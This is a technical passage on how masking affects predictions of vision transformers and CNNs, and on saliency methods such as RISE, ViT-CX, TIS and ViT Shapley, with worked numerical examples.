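Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how fills affect predictions. They call the absence of a feature "missingness", and the distortion that comes from imitating it "missingness bias". In one example, they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 misclassified the image whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient or a random selection, predicting "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". The scattered black squares make the picture look somewhat like a crossword puzzle.

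The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet validation images and two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Both were trained with the same basic augmentations. The team removed 16 by 16 patches step by step, in the same order for both networks. They painted the patches black for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens from the transformer's sequence, so that it processed only the remaining tokens.

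When half of each image was removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the fill caused the changes. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. By contrast, when ViT-S's prediction for the flatworm image changed, the new prediction was "sea slug".

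The ResNet did about as badly with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel as it did with black. Blurring reduced the bias but left much of the information in place, since a person could still roughly identify completely blurred images. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports the odd result that removing random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most salient regions first. This may be because scattered squares create more artificial edges than a compact hole does.

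The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S changes both the network and the way patches are removed. An appendix separates the two effects by also testing ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50 with either removal method, though dropping tokens worked better than blacking out pixels. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the architecture, and black patches are less harmful in a vision transformer than the ResNet results might suggest.

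The bias also affects explanations. LIME switches image regions on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random ones would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens uses no fill colour.

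In a second, more informative test, the team removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. On ViT-S, the model's own LIME maps changed the most, followed by maps from a copy trained with a different random seed, while ResNet maps and random maps changed few. On the ResNet, all four kinds of map, including the random ones, changed about the same number of predictions.

### Leaving a token out, or blocking attention to it

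A program can drop tokens because attention accepts a sequence of any length, but it must do so after adding the position embeddings. If it deleted patch 50 first, patch 51 would receive the position embedding for slot 50, and every later patch would also shift by one. Englebert and colleagues drop tokens at the same point in their sampling method. Dropping tokens also saves time. With half the patches gone, 99 tokens remain, including CLS, and each table of attention weights shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

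In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) drop one token at a time from ViT-B/16 and measure how each removal affects the model's output for the correct class. They then divide the average effect outside the object's bounding box by the average effect inside it. A ratio above 1 flags an image where the model may be relying on something like a watermark or the background.

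Programs usually process images in batches, which need sequences of equal length. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, therefore keep every token in the sequence and block attention to the removed ones. In every head of every layer, they set the attention scores for removed tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. If $K$ is the set of kept tokens, including CLS, and $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, the weights become

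$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \in K} \exp(s_{im})} \;\text{ for } j \in K, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \notin K$$

These are the weights the head would compute if the removed tokens did not exist. The first attention step therefore gives each kept token the same output under both methods. Layer normalization and the MLP work on each token separately, so the kept tokens enter the second block with identical hidden states. The same reasoning applies to every later block, so the final CLS token is also the same, apart from rounding. The removed tokens still pass through the network and collect information from the others, but no kept token receives anything from them.

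The equivalence fails if blocking starts at a later layer, because other tokens have already copied the patch's content by then. It also fails if only the CLS token stops attending to the patch, since other patches can pass the content on. For models that average all their final tokens instead of reading CLS, Covert and colleagues restrict the average to the kept tokens.

### Zero vectors, mask tokens and mean embeddings

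Two shortcuts look similar to blocking but give different results. One sets the attention weights on a token to zero after the softmax, and the other replaces the token's vector with zeros. Suppose one head in the first block computes the output for CLS from CLS itself, patch A and patch B. Their attention scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their values, simplified to one number each, are 1, 2 and 5. The table shows four ways to treat patch B.

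| Treatment of patch B | Weight on CLS | Weight on A | Weight on B | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 3.91 |
| Left out, or score set to minus infinity | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Token vector set to zero | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.36 |

Zeroing the weight after the softmax leaves the remaining weights summing to about a third, so the head's output shrinks even though CLS and patch A are unchanged.

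The last row assumes the simplest case, in which a zero vector produces a key and a value of zero. A zero key gives an attention score of 0, and since $e^0 = 1$, patch B still receives 21% of the weight. If the other scores were negative, patch B would receive the largest share. In real models, layer normalization and the key and value calculations usually add learned constants, so a zeroed token's key and value are not zero.

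The token also stops being zero at the first attention step, which adds information from the other tokens to it. From the second block onwards, it takes part like any other token. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* describes a zero vector as essentially removing the patch's information and pushing attention onto the remaining tokens. The patch's content is removed, but the token still receives attention.

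A mask token is a learned vector that marks a missing piece of the input. Language models such as BERT learn one by filling in hidden words, and some image models learn one in a similar way. A mask token works only if the model was trained with it. An ordinary image classifier has no mask token, and a new vector used as one would be another unfamiliar input.

A mean embedding is the average of many patch embeddings. It sounds more neutral than a colour, but before the first block it is nearly the same thing as a grey fill. The embedding step is linear, so averaging $n$ embedded patches gives the same vector as embedding the average patch $\bar{x}$:

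$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x^{(k)}E = \bar{x}E$$

The average of many natural patches is close to a flat square of the mean colour.

### What dropping tokens leaves unsolved

Kang and colleagues argue that dropping a token keeps the input within the model's natural input space. This is reasonable when one token is dropped but less convincing when a hundred are, because a classifier trained on full images always received all 196 patches.

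Covert and colleagues tested larger removals on ViT-Base classifiers for ten ImageNet classes, for X-rays of bones and joints, and for pet breeds. They removed random patches and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. On models without extra training, they tried blocking attention before the softmax, zeroing the attention weights after it, zeroing the pixels, zeroing the tokens, and pasting in random patches from the dataset. Most of these worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the predictions drifted further than those of models fine-tuned on masked images.

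This conflicts with Jain and colleagues, who retrained ViT-S with half its tokens dropped, found that it behaved much like the original, and concluded that vision transformers do not need retraining. They counted changes in the top class, which can stay the same even when confidence falls sharply, whereas Covert's team mainly used the KL divergence. But Covert's team saw a similar pattern in accuracy, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain the conflict. The models and datasets also differed. When removing more than a quarter of the patches, testing the model in question is safer than relying on either result.

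Some of the drift is legitimate, since removing half of an image at random usually removes real evidence. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) helps separate this loss of evidence from the effect of masking itself. It ranks the patches of each image by a score that tends to be higher for background than for objects, then masks them in the input of a ViT-B/16. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest scores, raised accuracy slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first reduced it sharply. So a large masked area does not by itself ruin the prediction if the object stays visible.

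Dropping tokens worked well on ImageNet, but blocking attention, which is equivalent, barely reduced missingness bias on chest X-rays compared with using black patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) measures this bias as the KL divergence between how often a model predicts each class on masked images and on clean ones. For a ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 with blocked attention. If there were two equally common classes, those values would mean that one class rose from 50% of predictions to 78% with black patches and 77% with blocked attention.

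Because the kept tokens carry their positions, a model could in principle recognise a fish from a fish-shaped hole. Balasubramanian (2023), in the published version of *Towards Improved Input Masking*, shows that the outline of a mask can leak the class and argues that data augmentation does not fully prevent this. Covert and colleagues found signs of the same leak when they removed the patches an explanation ranked highest and retrained classifiers on the resulting images. Their own method's maps seemed to do worse than several others in this test. When they retrained without position embeddings, however, removing small numbers of patches reduced accuracy fastest when their maps chose the patches.

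Some architectures cannot drop single tokens. Swin, a widely used hierarchical transformer, computes attention inside small square windows and repeatedly merges each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring tokens into one, and both steps need a full grid. Blocking attention to a token would not fully remove it, because merging would still combine its vector with those of its neighbours. Merging also limits how small a region a method can remove. *SpurLens* (2025) drops tokens in models that handle both images and text, and one of them, Qwen2-VL, merges patches of 14 by 14 pixels into tokens that cover 28 by 28. If any part of such a block belongs to the object being removed, the whole block must be dropped.

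A token is also either present or absent, but many methods find a mask by adjusting it in tiny steps, which requires partly removed patches or pixels, so these methods still need fills. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of a heavily distorted copy of the image and a blurred copy. When the method's budget for visible pixels is 0.25, a fully removed pixel is one quarter distorted copy and three quarters blurred copy. The distorted copy is meant to stop the method from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring.

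### Fine-tuning on masked images

If masked images are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to train it on them. Covert and colleagues start from the original classifier $f$ and fine-tune a copy $g$, called a surrogate. For each training image $x$ they choose how many patches to keep, with every number equally likely, and pick that many at random. They then train $g$ to reproduce, from the visible patches $x_s$ alone, the prediction that $f$ makes for the full image:

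$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, g(x_s)\big)\right]$$

The best possible surrogate outputs the average of $f$'s predictions over all images that share the visible patches, $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_s]$. An "absent" patch is therefore one that could contain anything consistent with the rest of the image. The choice of fill matters much less after fine-tuning, because the model has learned to treat a constant fill as a mask token. Zeroed patches and blocked attention performed about equally well after fine-tuning, and both beat every method without it.

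The drawback is that the map now explains $g$ instead of the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier looks only for a collar, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if it finds one and 0.1 if it does not. In the training data, 80% of images with visible fur contain a collar, compared with 10% of all images. When the collar's patches are hidden and the fur is visible, the ideal surrogate outputs 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When the fur is hidden too, it outputs 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The fur therefore appears to add 0.56 to the probability of "dog", although the original classifier ignores it.

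Jain and colleagues note that a finding about a retrained model may not hold for the original. Retraining their ViT-S from scratch also took about 20 hours on four GPUs. Phang and colleagues treat the two cases as different notions of saliency. A map made with a fixed classifier shows what that classifier relies on, while a map made with classifiers that keep training on masked images shows what any classifier of that kind could use. In their tests, the second approach usually located objects better, as expected if it finds all the useful evidence rather than only what one model uses.

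Developers can avoid this problem by training the classifier with random masking from the start, so that the deployed model can itself handle missing patches. This does not help with the many classifiers already trained on full images.

### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct only its logits. Their method, MCal, multiplies the logits $z$ of a masked image by a matrix and adds a constant vector, $R(z) = Wz + b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the class the model predicted for the clean image. The bias from masking tends to grow with the number of missing patches, so they fit a separate correction for each level of masking. Every local minimum of the fitting problem is also a global minimum, and the training runs they timed took five seconds or less.

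On the chest X-rays, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling patches with the mean colour left a bias of 0.097, and fine-tuning the whole network on masked images left 0.027. On brain scans, fine-tuning did best, with a bias of 0.0007. The comparison favours MCal somewhat, because it used a separate correction for each masking level, while a single fine-tuned network handled all levels. With a single correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning.

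Low bias on this measure means only that the class frequencies match those from before masking. If masking hides a tumour, "healthy" predictions should become more common, so a correction that restores the old frequencies may hide a real effect. MCal also uses only the logits, so it cannot recover evidence lost earlier in the network. The corrected classifier is still a different model from the original, though much closer to it than a retrained one.

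For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ would hold 1,001,000 parameters. Sridhar and colleagues warn that so many parameters can overfit, and suggest regularisation or a diagonal matrix that rescales each logit separately. Their image experiments used only medical data with far fewer classes, so the results do not show how well the correction would work for ImageNet models, which researchers use to test most saliency methods.

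## Combining many masked runs into one map

A map for ViT-B/16 needs 196 scores, one for each patch, but a single masked run gives only one number. Hiding one patch at a time would give a score for every patch, but many scores would be close to zero because the remaining patches carry much of the same information. Many interventional methods therefore hide large parts of the image at once, run the model on dozens or thousands of masked versions, and calculate each patch's score from all the results.

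### Adding up masks by their scores

A mask $M_i$ gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully visible). If $s_i$ is the model's target-class score for the image under mask $i$, the simplest way to combine $K$ masks is a weighted sum:

$$S(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i M_i(u)$$

A pixel gets a high value if the masks that show it tend to keep the score high.

RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, makes each random mask by drawing a 7 by 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability 0.5, enlarging the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cropping a 224 by 224 window at a random position. One cell covers as much of the image as a 2 by 2 block of ViT-B/16's patches. RISE masks cells because hiding each pixel independently could disturb the classifier in odd ways and would allow far too many possible masks to sample well. The original experiments used 4,000 masks for one convolutional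 network and 8,000 for another.

RISE then divides the sum by the number of masks and by the expected mask value at that pixel. The result estimates the average score over all the masks that show the pixel:

$$\frac{1}{K\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i M_i(u) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid M(u) = 1\,]$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives the same reading, with the proviso that it ignores the partly visible pixels that smooth enlargement creates.

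In an average of this kind, irrelevant pixels do not score zero. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 on a typical masked image, a patch of irrelevant sky also gets about 0.7, because hiding or showing it makes no difference. Only the differences between pixels are informative, and random variation can easily obscure them. RISE divides by each pixel's expected coverage, which is 0.5 everywhere, so the division rescales the map without changing the ranking. It does not correct for actual coverage, which varies by chance. Suppose each mask fully shows or fully hides each pixel, and all 4,000 masked images score exactly 0.9. All pixels then matter equally, but their map values would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.014 because of random differences in coverage. Petsiuk and colleagues show some maps in which RISE finds the important features but leaves noise in the background,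 which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes its masks from the classifier, a convolutional network, instead of generating them at random. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are large where the channel responds to something in the image. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the model on the result. The channel's raw weight is the resulting score minus the score for a baseline image. A softmax over the channels turns these raw weights into positive numbers that sum to 1. The final map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

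The softmax cancels the baseline, since subtracting the same number from every raw weight leaves its output unchanged. It also makes every weight positive, so a channel whose mask ruins the prediction still adds slightly to the scores of the pixels it shows instead of lowering them. If all the masked images score about the same, the weights are nearly equal and the map is close to a plain average of the feature maps, which would look the same for any target class.

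### ViT-CX: masks from the model's own tokens

ViT-CX (Xie et al.) applies this idea to vision transformers. It runs the clean image through ViT-B/16 and takes the patch tokens from the output of the attention step in the last block. Each token contains 768 numbers. Arranging the first number of every token on the 14 by 14 grid gives one feature map, the second number gives another, and so on, for 768 maps in total. ViT-CX enlarges each map to the size of the image and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

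Many of the 768 masks are nearly the same. Over the ImageNet validation set, the average cosine similarity between two masks of the same image was 0.92, where 1 means they differ only in overall brightness. Part of that similarity comes from the measure: masks contain no negative values, so even two masks filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. Still, Xie and colleagues found far more variety among the masks from a ResNet-50, and warn that grouping those would lose a lot of information.

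ViT-CX starts with each mask in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all remaining groups are more than 0.1 apart, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. It then averages the masks within each group. The number of groups depends on the image and averages 63 for ViT-B/16.

ViT-CX derives its masks from internal features but applies them to pixels. It multiplies the original image by a mask and runs the model on the result, recomputing every hidden state rather than overwriting tokens. The meaning of the scores therefore doesn't depend on how much location information tokens keep in the last block, which is disputed. If a token there no longer represents its own patch, the masks will have unhelpful shapes, but each score will still measure the effect of the pixels that the mask hid.

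### The goldfish and the added noise

A feature can be large on the background and small on the object, in which case its mask hides the object and the score should fall sharply. For a photograph of a goldfish, ViT-B/16 gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.998, and still gave it 0.973 after one such mask hid the fish. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the hidden pixels all being close to zero, which left a goldfish-shaped hole. They suggest that vision transformers are especially good at recognising shapes.

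ViT-CX breaks up the flat area with random noise. It draws a noise image $Z$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and adds it in proportion to how strongly the mask hides each pixel, so that $\varepsilon_i = (1 - M_i) \odot Z$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Noise also lowers the score a little for reasons unrelated to the mask. To compensate, the method adds the same noise to the unmasked image, measures the loss, and gives it back:

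$$s_i = f(x \odot M_i + \varepsilon_i)_y + \left[f(x)_y - f(x + \varepsilon_i)_y\right]$$

The table applies the formula to two masks of the goldfish picture.

| | Mask that hides the fish | Mask that shows the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Masked image | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| Masked image with noise | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| Full image with the same noise | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Loss from noise alone (0.998 minus the row above) | 0.007 | 0.012 |
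| **Corrected score** | **0.012** | **0.993** |

The correction removes almost all of the first mask's credit and barely changes the second's. It assumes that noise lowers the model's score for a masked image as much as for the full image. This assumption is harmless here because the drop is tiny, but it would matter for a model that is more sensitive to noise.

The hole's shape may not fully explain the score of 0.973. Adding noise lowered the score to 0.005, even though noise this weak would leave the hole's outline visible to a person. Because the masks are soft, a pixel with a mask value of 0.05 keeps a faint trace of its colour, so a dim copy of the fish may have remained inside the hole until the noise obscured it. Either way, the uncorrected score included evidence that was not in the background.

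### Why coverage can swamp the map

The coverage of a pixel is its average value over all the masks:

$$\rho(u) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} M_i(u)$$

Random masks show every pixel roughly equally often, but masks made from features show some regions more than others, since many features may respond to the same region. The weighted sum is then biased toward the regions shown most often.

To see how badly, let $\mu$ be the average score over all the masks and write each score as $s_i = \mu + \beta_i$, so that $\beta_i$ is the amount by which mask $i$ does better or worse than average. The weighted sum splits into two parts:

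$$S(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i M_i(u) + \mu K \rho(u)$$

The first part depends on which masks had high scores, and the second is coverage multiplied by a constant. When nearly all the scores are close to 1, $\mu$ is large and most of the $\beta_i$ are tiny, so the map mostly shows coverage.

Suppose 62 of 63 masks score 0.962 and the remaining one, which hides the object, scores 0.20. The average score is 0.95. The positive $\beta_i$ add up to about 0.75 and the single negative one is about −0.75, so the first part can differ between two pixels by at most 1.5. If one pixel has a coverage of 0.6 and another has 0.5, the second part differs by 0.95 × 63 × 0.1, or about 6, which is too large for the mask that hides the object to offset.

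ViT-CX therefore divides the sum by the coverage:

$$S_c(u) = \frac{S(u)}{\rho(u)} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i \frac{M_i(u)}{\rho(u)} + \mu K$$

The second part is still large, but it is now the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 for display removes it. For a photograph of a dog sled, the map before division closely resembled the coverage map, and after division it highlighted sensible regions. If no mask shows a pixel, ViT-CX sets that pixel's value to zero, which puts untested pixels at the bottom of the ranking.

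This situation is common. ViT-B/16's average score over the ViT-CX masks was above 0.9 for 20.95% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Among those images, the average variance of the scores was 0.036. Xie and colleagues call this small, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19. Since the scores cannot go much above 1, they can average more than 0.9 and still spread that widely only if a few are very low. The runs with those low scores hold most of the information about where the evidence is, so letting coverage outweigh them does even more harm.

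Xie and colleagues take the high averages as a sign of overdetermination, the redundancy described earlier. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the masks resemble one another and hide most pixels only partly, so the masked images could all score well because the same dog is visible in each. Jiang and colleagues test for overdetermination more directly by searching for minimal sufficient sets. The case for dividing by coverage doesn't depend on whether predictions are overdetermined, since the derivation needs only high scores and uneven masks.

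### Which parts of ViT-CX do the work

An ablation removes one component of a method at a time to see how much each contributes. Xie and colleagues ran one on DeiT-B, a vision transformer the same size as ViT-B/16.

| Version | Masks | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ViT-CX | 70 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.93% | 1.15 |
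| No clustering | 768 | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.52% | 8.23 |
| Random masks | 5,000 | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.12% | 77.78 |
| No noise correction | 70 | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.78% | 0.98 |
| No division by coverage | 70 | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.37% | 1.12 |
| Neither correction | 70 | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.56% | 0.95 |

Clustering makes the method about seven times faster with almost no loss of quality. Division by coverage matters most. Removing it lowers insertion minus deletion from 0.591 to 0.424. Removing only the noise correction lowers it to 0.461, and removing both lowers it to 0.347.

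Even with both corrections and 5,000 masks, the random-mask version does much worse than 70 masks made from features. This suggests that mask shape matters a great deal, at least on this model. A mask that follows an object's outline can hide all of it at once. Random masks usually leave some of the object visible, and if the classifier needs only a part to recognize it, the output will hardly change.

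### Three rules, three rankings

Dividing the sum by coverage gives the average score over the masks that show a pixel. *BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) then subtracts the average score over the masks that hide the pixel, a refinement it credits to Hatakeyama and colleagues. An irrelevant pixel then gets a value near zero, and a pixel that lowers the class score gets a negative value.

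These three rules can disagree completely. Suppose an image has three patches, A, B and C, and a method runs the model on four masks:

| Visible patches | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.90 |
| A | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99 |

For patch A, the sum is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 2.75. Three masks show it, so its average when visible is 0.917. The one mask that hides it scores 0.99, so the difference is −0.073. The same steps for the other patches give:

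| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| Sum of scores | 2.75 | 1.94 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| Average when visible | 0.917 | 0.970 | 0.900 | B, A, C |
| Average when hidden | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.947 | |
| Visible minus hidden | −0.073 | 0.070 | −0.047 | B, C, A |

The sum puts A first only because three of the four masks show it. Pairs of masks that differ by a single patch show each patch's effect more clearly. Adding B to A raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95, adding C to A changes nothing, and adding A to B lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.95. These comparisons rank B first, C second and A last, the same order that "visible minus hidden" gives.

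The disagreement between the last two rules disappears when every patch has the same coverage. Let $V$ be a patch's average when visible, $H$ its average when hidden, and $\rho$ its coverage, with all-or-nothing masks. The average over all the masks is the same for every patch:

$$\mu = \rho V + (1 - \rho) H$$

Solving for $H$ and subtracting it from $V$ gives

$$V - H = \frac{V - \mu}{1 - \rho}$$

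If $\rho$ is the same for every patch, the right-hand side is $V$ shifted and stretched by constants, so $V$, $V - H$ and the plain sum, which equals $K\rho V$, all rank the patches identically. With unequal coverage, the denominator differs between patches. Patch A is 0.018 below the average and patch C is 0.035 below, but dividing by 0.25 for A and 0.75 for C gives −0.073 and −0.047.

Even "visible minus hidden" is not entirely accurate for C. It gives C a score of −0.047, although adding C to A had no effect, because the only mask that shows C also shows A and hides B. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes this as misattribution, in which irrelevant regions gain credit by being visible at the same time as relevant ones. Such coincidences even out as the number of random masks grows, but they may not with masks made from a model's features, because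 two patches that resemble each other may appear together in almost every mask. Adding more masks of the same kind will not separate them.

A regression can separate them if the masks vary enough. Fitting a baseline and one additive score per patch to the four runs above gives exactly −0.04 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C. It also gives a baseline of 0.94, the predicted score with nothing visible. No run hid every patch, so this figure is an extrapolation, and a real classifier would be unlikely to match it.

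BOREx chooses its masks as it goes along. It starts from a map made by any other method and uses a statistical model to pick the square region whose score would be most informative. It then runs the vision model on the image twice, once with only that square visible and once with only that square hidden, and subtracts the second score from the first. This difference equals the square's insertion effect plus its removal effect, minus an amount that is the same for every region of the image, so squares of the same size rank by the average of the two effects. Including the insertion effect helps with a picture of several goldfish, where hiding one fish may barely change the score because the others remain.

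### Transformer Input Sampling

Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), the method of Englebert and colleagues, keeps the idea of masks made from features but drops tokens instead of altering pixels, so it needs neither a fill nor a correction for one. It works as follows:

1. Run the clean image and collect the patch tokens from every layer. For ViT-B/16 this gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 feature maps, each with 196 values.
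2. Group the feature maps with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, into 1,024 clusters. The centre of each cluster is again a list of 196 values.
3. In each centre, mark the 98 patches with the highest values as visible and the other 98 as hidden.
4. For each of the 1,024 masks, run the model on the 98 visible tokens and the CLS token, and record the probability of the target class, $w_i$.
5. Give each patch $j$ its average probability over the masks that show it:

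$$\text{TIS}(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i(j)}{\sum_i M_i(j)}$$

The denominator again corrects for coverage. Each mask shows exactly half the patches, so a patch appears in 512 masks on average, but a patch that responds strongly to many features will appear in far more.

ViT-CX masks differ in how much of the image they show, and a mask may score well only because it hides little. TIS avoids this problem by keeping the same number of patches visible in every mask, so a higher score means a better choice of patches. However, TIS tests the model only at half visibility. If almost any half of the image is enough for the prediction, the probabilities are all close to 1 and the map has very little contrast before rescaling.

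TIS uses many more masks than ViT-CX, but each run takes less compute because it processes half as many tokens, and TIS needs only one run per mask, while the ViT-CX formula requires two. *Learn to Rank* (2026) timed TIS at 0.416 seconds per image and ViT-CX at 0.763. Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 masks and little gain beyond 1,024.

Both methods score a patch by the model's average output when the patch is visible, without subtracting the average when it is hidden. Their masks hide some patches more often than others, so subtracting can change the ranking, as it does in the three-patch example. It would need no further runs, since the same runs provide both averages.

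### Shapley values

All the rules so far depend on which masks a method uses. The Shapley value removes that dependence by considering every possible set of visible patches. It comes from game theory, where it was designed to divide a group's profit among its members.

Let $v(T)$ be the target-class probability when only the patches in set $T$ are visible, out of $d$ patches in total. The Shapley value of patch $j$ is

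$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{T \not\ni j} \binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1}\left[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\right]$$

The bracket is the change in the score when patch $j$ is added to the patches in $T$. The factors in front average this change over all sets of a given size, and then over all sizes from 0 to $d - 1$. An equivalent procedure starts from a blank image, reveals the patches one at a time in random order, and records the change in the score when patch $j$ appears. The average of this change over all orders is the Shapley value.

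Covert and colleagues mention several attractive properties of this definition. The values add up to the full-image score minus the blank-image score. Two patches that always contribute equally get equal values, and a patch that never changes the score gets zero.

The Shapley value combines a patch's insertion effect (where $T$ is empty), its removal effect (where $T$ holds all the other patches), and its effects for every other $T$. With only two patches, it is the average of the insertion and removal effects. For the cat's ears in the earlier example, this average is 0.45 in all three models, so Shapley values don't distinguish those models either.

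A patch's score can depend heavily on how often a method samples sets of each size. If a method keeps each of 196 patches with probability 0.5, about 95% of its masks show between 84 and 112 patches. Shapley values instead give the same total weight to sets of 5 patches as to sets of 98. Suppose any one of ten patches is enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.95. With half-visible masks, a given patch changes the probability only when the other nine are hidden, which happens with probability 1/512. Its "visible minus hidden" value is therefore about 0.0018, well below the chance variation in a RISE map made from 4,000 masks. Its Shapley value is 0.09, a tenth of the total, because Shapley values give far more weight to nearly empty images, in which a single patch decides the outcome.

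Shapley values therefore depend heavily on how the model handles missing patches, which is why Covert and colleagues compute $v(T)$ with their fine-tuned surrogate.

Computing exact values would require running the model on all $2^{196}$ sets. KernelSHAP, the regression method introduced earlier, estimates them from a sample, but it converges slowly on vision transformers. Even with a faster variant that pairs every sampled set with its complement, Covert and colleagues needed roughly 300,000 to 1,200,000 runs of the model per image, which took between 30 minutes and two hours.

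### Training a network to estimate them

ViT Shapley, the method of Covert and colleagues, does this work in advance by training a second vision transformer, the explainer. The explainer takes an image and outputs an estimated Shapley value for every patch and every class in one pass. Training it directly on correct Shapley values is impractical because they take too much computation.

The method relies on a known result: of all the ways to assign one score to each patch, Shapley values give the best additive approximation to $v$, provided the errors carry the right weights. The explainer can therefore learn from individual masked runs. For a training image $x$ and class $y$, training minimises

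$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(v(T) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in T}\phi_j(x, y)\Big)^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j(x, y) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

where $N$ is the full set of patches. If the surrogate gives 0.10 for a blank image and 0.60 for the patches in $T$, the explainer's values for those patches should add up to 0.50. If they add up to 0.30, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the explainer to reduce it.

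The method gets the right weights by sampling some sets more often than others during training. The probability of drawing a set of size $k$ is proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, so with $d = 196$ patches, a set of size 1 is about 49 times as likely as a set of size 98. To satisfy the constraint, the method sums the explainer's raw outputs, subtracts that sum from the required total, and spreads the difference evenly over the patches.

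The explainer starts as a copy of the surrogate, with one more attention block and three ordinary layers in place of the classification layer. For every training image, the program draws 32 sets as 16 complementary pairs. Training on two graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 60 hours for the bone and joint X-rays. Once trained, the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds to produce an explanation for all the classes together, compared with about 8 seconds for Covert and colleagues' version of RISE.

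Covert and colleagues also prove that reducing the training loss reduces an upper limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2H_{d-1}(L - L^*)}$$

The left side is the average distance between the estimated and exact values. $L$ is the explainer's loss, $L^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, about 5.85 for 196 patches. $L^*$ is usually above zero because additive scores cannot exactly fit a model whose patches interact. The limit shows that the estimates approach the exact values as the loss approaches $L^*$, but it is loose. A gap of only 0.01 between $L$ and $L^*$ would still allow an error of 0.34, when all the values add up to at most 1. $L^*$ is also unknown in practice, and Covert and colleagues do not recommend using the limit to evaluate an explainer.

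### The objection that the explainer is opaque

Xie and colleagues object that the explainer is itself a black box that may need its own explanation. They add that training takes so much computation that ViT Shapley has been tested only on small datasets, so its performance on larger ones such as the full ImageNet is hard to judge. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier network trained to predict masks is an additional model that someone has to verify.

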